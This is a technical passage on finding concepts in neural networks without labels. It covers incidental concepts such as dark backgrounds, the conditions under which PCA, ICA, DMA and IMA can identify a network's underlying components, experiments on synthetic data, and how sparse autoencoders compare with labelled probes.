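Finding incidental concepts is useful in practice because a network that relies on them makes avoidable mistakes. Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, describe a ResNet-50 that mistook a traffic light at night for a jack-o'-lantern. The concept of darkness explained the mistake, and they found that most jack-o'-lantern photos had dark backgrounds.

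The dataset has no label for darkness, but a method could recover this concept fairly easily because darkness covers much of the image and appears in most photos of the class. Separating darkness from the pumpkin is harder. Suppose darkness adds 3 to the jack-o'-lantern score and an orange glow adds 1. If a method found one direction for both, the researcher would see a "jack-o'-lantern look" that added 4 and would have no reason to suspect that the background contributed.

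A small watermark is harder to recover, but it can still matter a lot if the network relies on it whenever it appears.

The exceptions can also form a group. If most jack-o'-lantern photos are dark, the few taken in daylight are a hidden subclass that the network may often misclassify. According to Yang and colleagues, Sohoni and colleagues found in 2020 that subclasses with very different accuracies often form separate clusters in the last layer, and used this to make classifiers more reliable on the neglected subclasses. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, hidden classes separated even without a difference in accuracy.

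Neither example measures how often a method finds an incidental concept, because the researchers did not vary how common the concept was. Dreyer and colleagues list tests in controlled settings as future work for PURE. In one such test, researchers would add a watermark to a known share of a class's photos, train a network on them, and repeat this with smaller shares until each method stopped finding the watermark. They should also measure whether the watermark changes the network's predictions, since a method can't find a concept that the network ignores.

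### When recovery without labels is guaranteed

If a method finds a plausible concept, someone can always ask whether a different set of directions would have been just as plausible. Leemann and colleagues ask when the data allow only one answer. They assume that an image depends on *K* underlying components, such as a bird's wing colour and beak length, with values *z*. A network turns the image into an activation vector

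*a* = *Dz*,

where *D* is an unknown *K* × *K* matrix that can be inverted. A method succeeds if it finds a matrix *M* for which the entries of *Ma* are the components, each on its own. The order and scale of the components may change, because nothing in the activations determines either.

No method can identify a unique set of components without further assumptions, because any invertible matrix turns one possible set into another. The table lists four sets of assumptions that make the components unique.

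| Method | Assumption about the components | Assumption about the network or images |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | Uncorrelated, with unequal variances | Components have orthogonal directions |
| Independent component analysis (ICA) | Independent, and at most one follows a bell curve | None beyond *a* = *Dz* |
| Disjoint mechanism analysis (DMA) | None | Each component changes different pixels |
| Independent mechanism analysis (IMA) | None | The components' effects on the pixels are orthogonal, and their relative sizes vary |

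A small example shows how ICA can succeed where PCA fails. Suppose two independent components are each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and a network stores them on two neurons without mixing them. The four possible activation vectors are the corners of a square. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes their coordinates to (1.41, 0), (0, 1.41), (−1.41, 0) and (0, −1.41). The two new coordinates are still uncorrelated, so PCA can't tell the two sets of axes apart. But the new coordinates aren't independent, because one is zero exactly when the other isn't, so ICA can reject the rotated axes. If both components followed bell curves with the same variance, the points would form a cloud that looks the same at every angle, and ICA would fail too.

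Independence is a strong requirement because real concepts often occur together, as darkness and jack-o'-lanterns do, or wings and beaks. DMA avoids this requirement by examining how the activations depend on pixels. Suppose one neuron stores wing colour plus beak length and another stores wing colour minus beak length. Changing a pixel on the wing or the beak affects both neurons. Adding the two neurons' values cancels beak length, leaving a value that depends only on the wing's pixels. DMA searches for combinations that depend on non-overlapping sets of pixels, and it works even if wing colour and beak length are strongly correlated.

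IMA allows components to affect the same pixels, as long as their effects are orthogonal. It also requires that the components don't always affect the image equally. If they did, there would be no basis for choosing between, for example, dividing an empty sky into left and right halves and dividing it into upper and lower halves.

DMA and IMA also require that the network be unaffected by any change in the image that the components couldn't have caused. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that most practical cases don't strictly meet these conditions. A watermark in a corner comes close to meeting DMA's conditions, since it changes pixels that the object doesn't affect, but the triangular shape of a dog's ear does not, because fur colour affects the same pixels.

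The most important restriction is that all four theorems assume exactly as many components as neurons, so they don't cover superposition. In the triangle of three features on two neurons, *Ma* contains only two numbers, too few to give each of the three components its own value. An SAE can sometimes recover all three because it also assumes that few are active at once, but none of these theorems guarantees that it will.

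### Tests with known components

Leemann and colleagues tested the theory on a network whose labels didn't match its components. They used pictures of simple objects that varied in six properties, and trained a network with a six-number activation vector to sort them into eight classes. Each class depended on a combination of object colour, wall colour, shape and orientation.

The score in the table is 1 if each direction found by a method predicts exactly one property and each property matches one direction. The researchers also made the floor and background colours tend to match, to different degrees.

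| Directions | No correlation | Weakest correlation | Medium | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| PCA | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| ICA | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| IMA | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| DMA | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

ICA did far better than the other methods when the properties were independent, as the theory predicts, but lost most of its advantage when two of them were correlated. DMA did best in every correlated setting, though only by a small margin when the correlation was weakest or strongest. ICA partly recovered at the strongest correlation, possibly because the two matching colours then behave almost like a single property.

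Unlabelled methods can therefore recover some of the properties that several classes share. But the best score was 0.65, in a network with only six neurons and no need for superposition. On two artificial datasets that met the assumptions exactly, DMA or IMA reached a perfect score, so the trained network probably scored lower because it did not meet them.

Leemann and colleagues also applied DMA to a ResNet-50 trained to recognise bird species. One of the 30 directions they extracted had white birds at one end and black birds at the other, and it correlated well with human annotations of the birds' main colour. Many species share a colour, so no species label describes this concept. The theorem doesn't strictly apply here, because the layer had 512 numbers and they extracted only 30 directions. Checking a direction this way also requires human annotations, so it can only confirm concepts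 that someone has already named.

For SAEs, the synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues is less encouraging, since most designs missed the great majority of the known features.

### Contests over named concepts

Researchers more often test SAEs on concepts they can name in advance. Using AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, Wu, Arora and colleagues found that even simple baselines outperform SAEs at steering language models. Hesse and colleagues cite AxBench among the challenges facing SAEs.

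It makes sense that an SAE would lose such comparisons, because a method that starts with the concept's name or labelled examples can target that concept directly, while an SAE must have learned a unit that happens to match it. Suppose an SAE's "animal" unit does not activate on dogs, and dogs make up a fifth of all animals. A detector that uses only this unit misses at least a fifth of the animals. A linear probe fitted to labelled photos can avoid this error by also giving weight to the dog direction.

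This is a good reason to use labels when the goal is to detect or remove a known concept. Bağcı and colleagues showed that DUNE can outperform SAEs at removing objects from captions, but they did not compare it with a direction fitted to labelled photos.

The comparisons are much weaker evidence about unknown concepts. Nobody could have fitted a probe for dark backgrounds before suspecting that they mattered. An unlabelled method only has to help a researcher notice the dark backgrounds, even if the direction it finds is imprecise, because the researcher can then collect dark and light photos and fit a better direction.

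A fair test of discovery would hide the concepts from every method until the end. Using the merged version of CIFAR-10, researchers could apply PURE, DUNE and an SAE to a network trained on the five merged labels, and count how many of the ten original classes each method recovers without being given that number. They should also count the units that match none of the ten classes, and check whether those units respond to something consistent, such as a blue background. Otherwise a method could get a perfect score simply by producing thousands of units.
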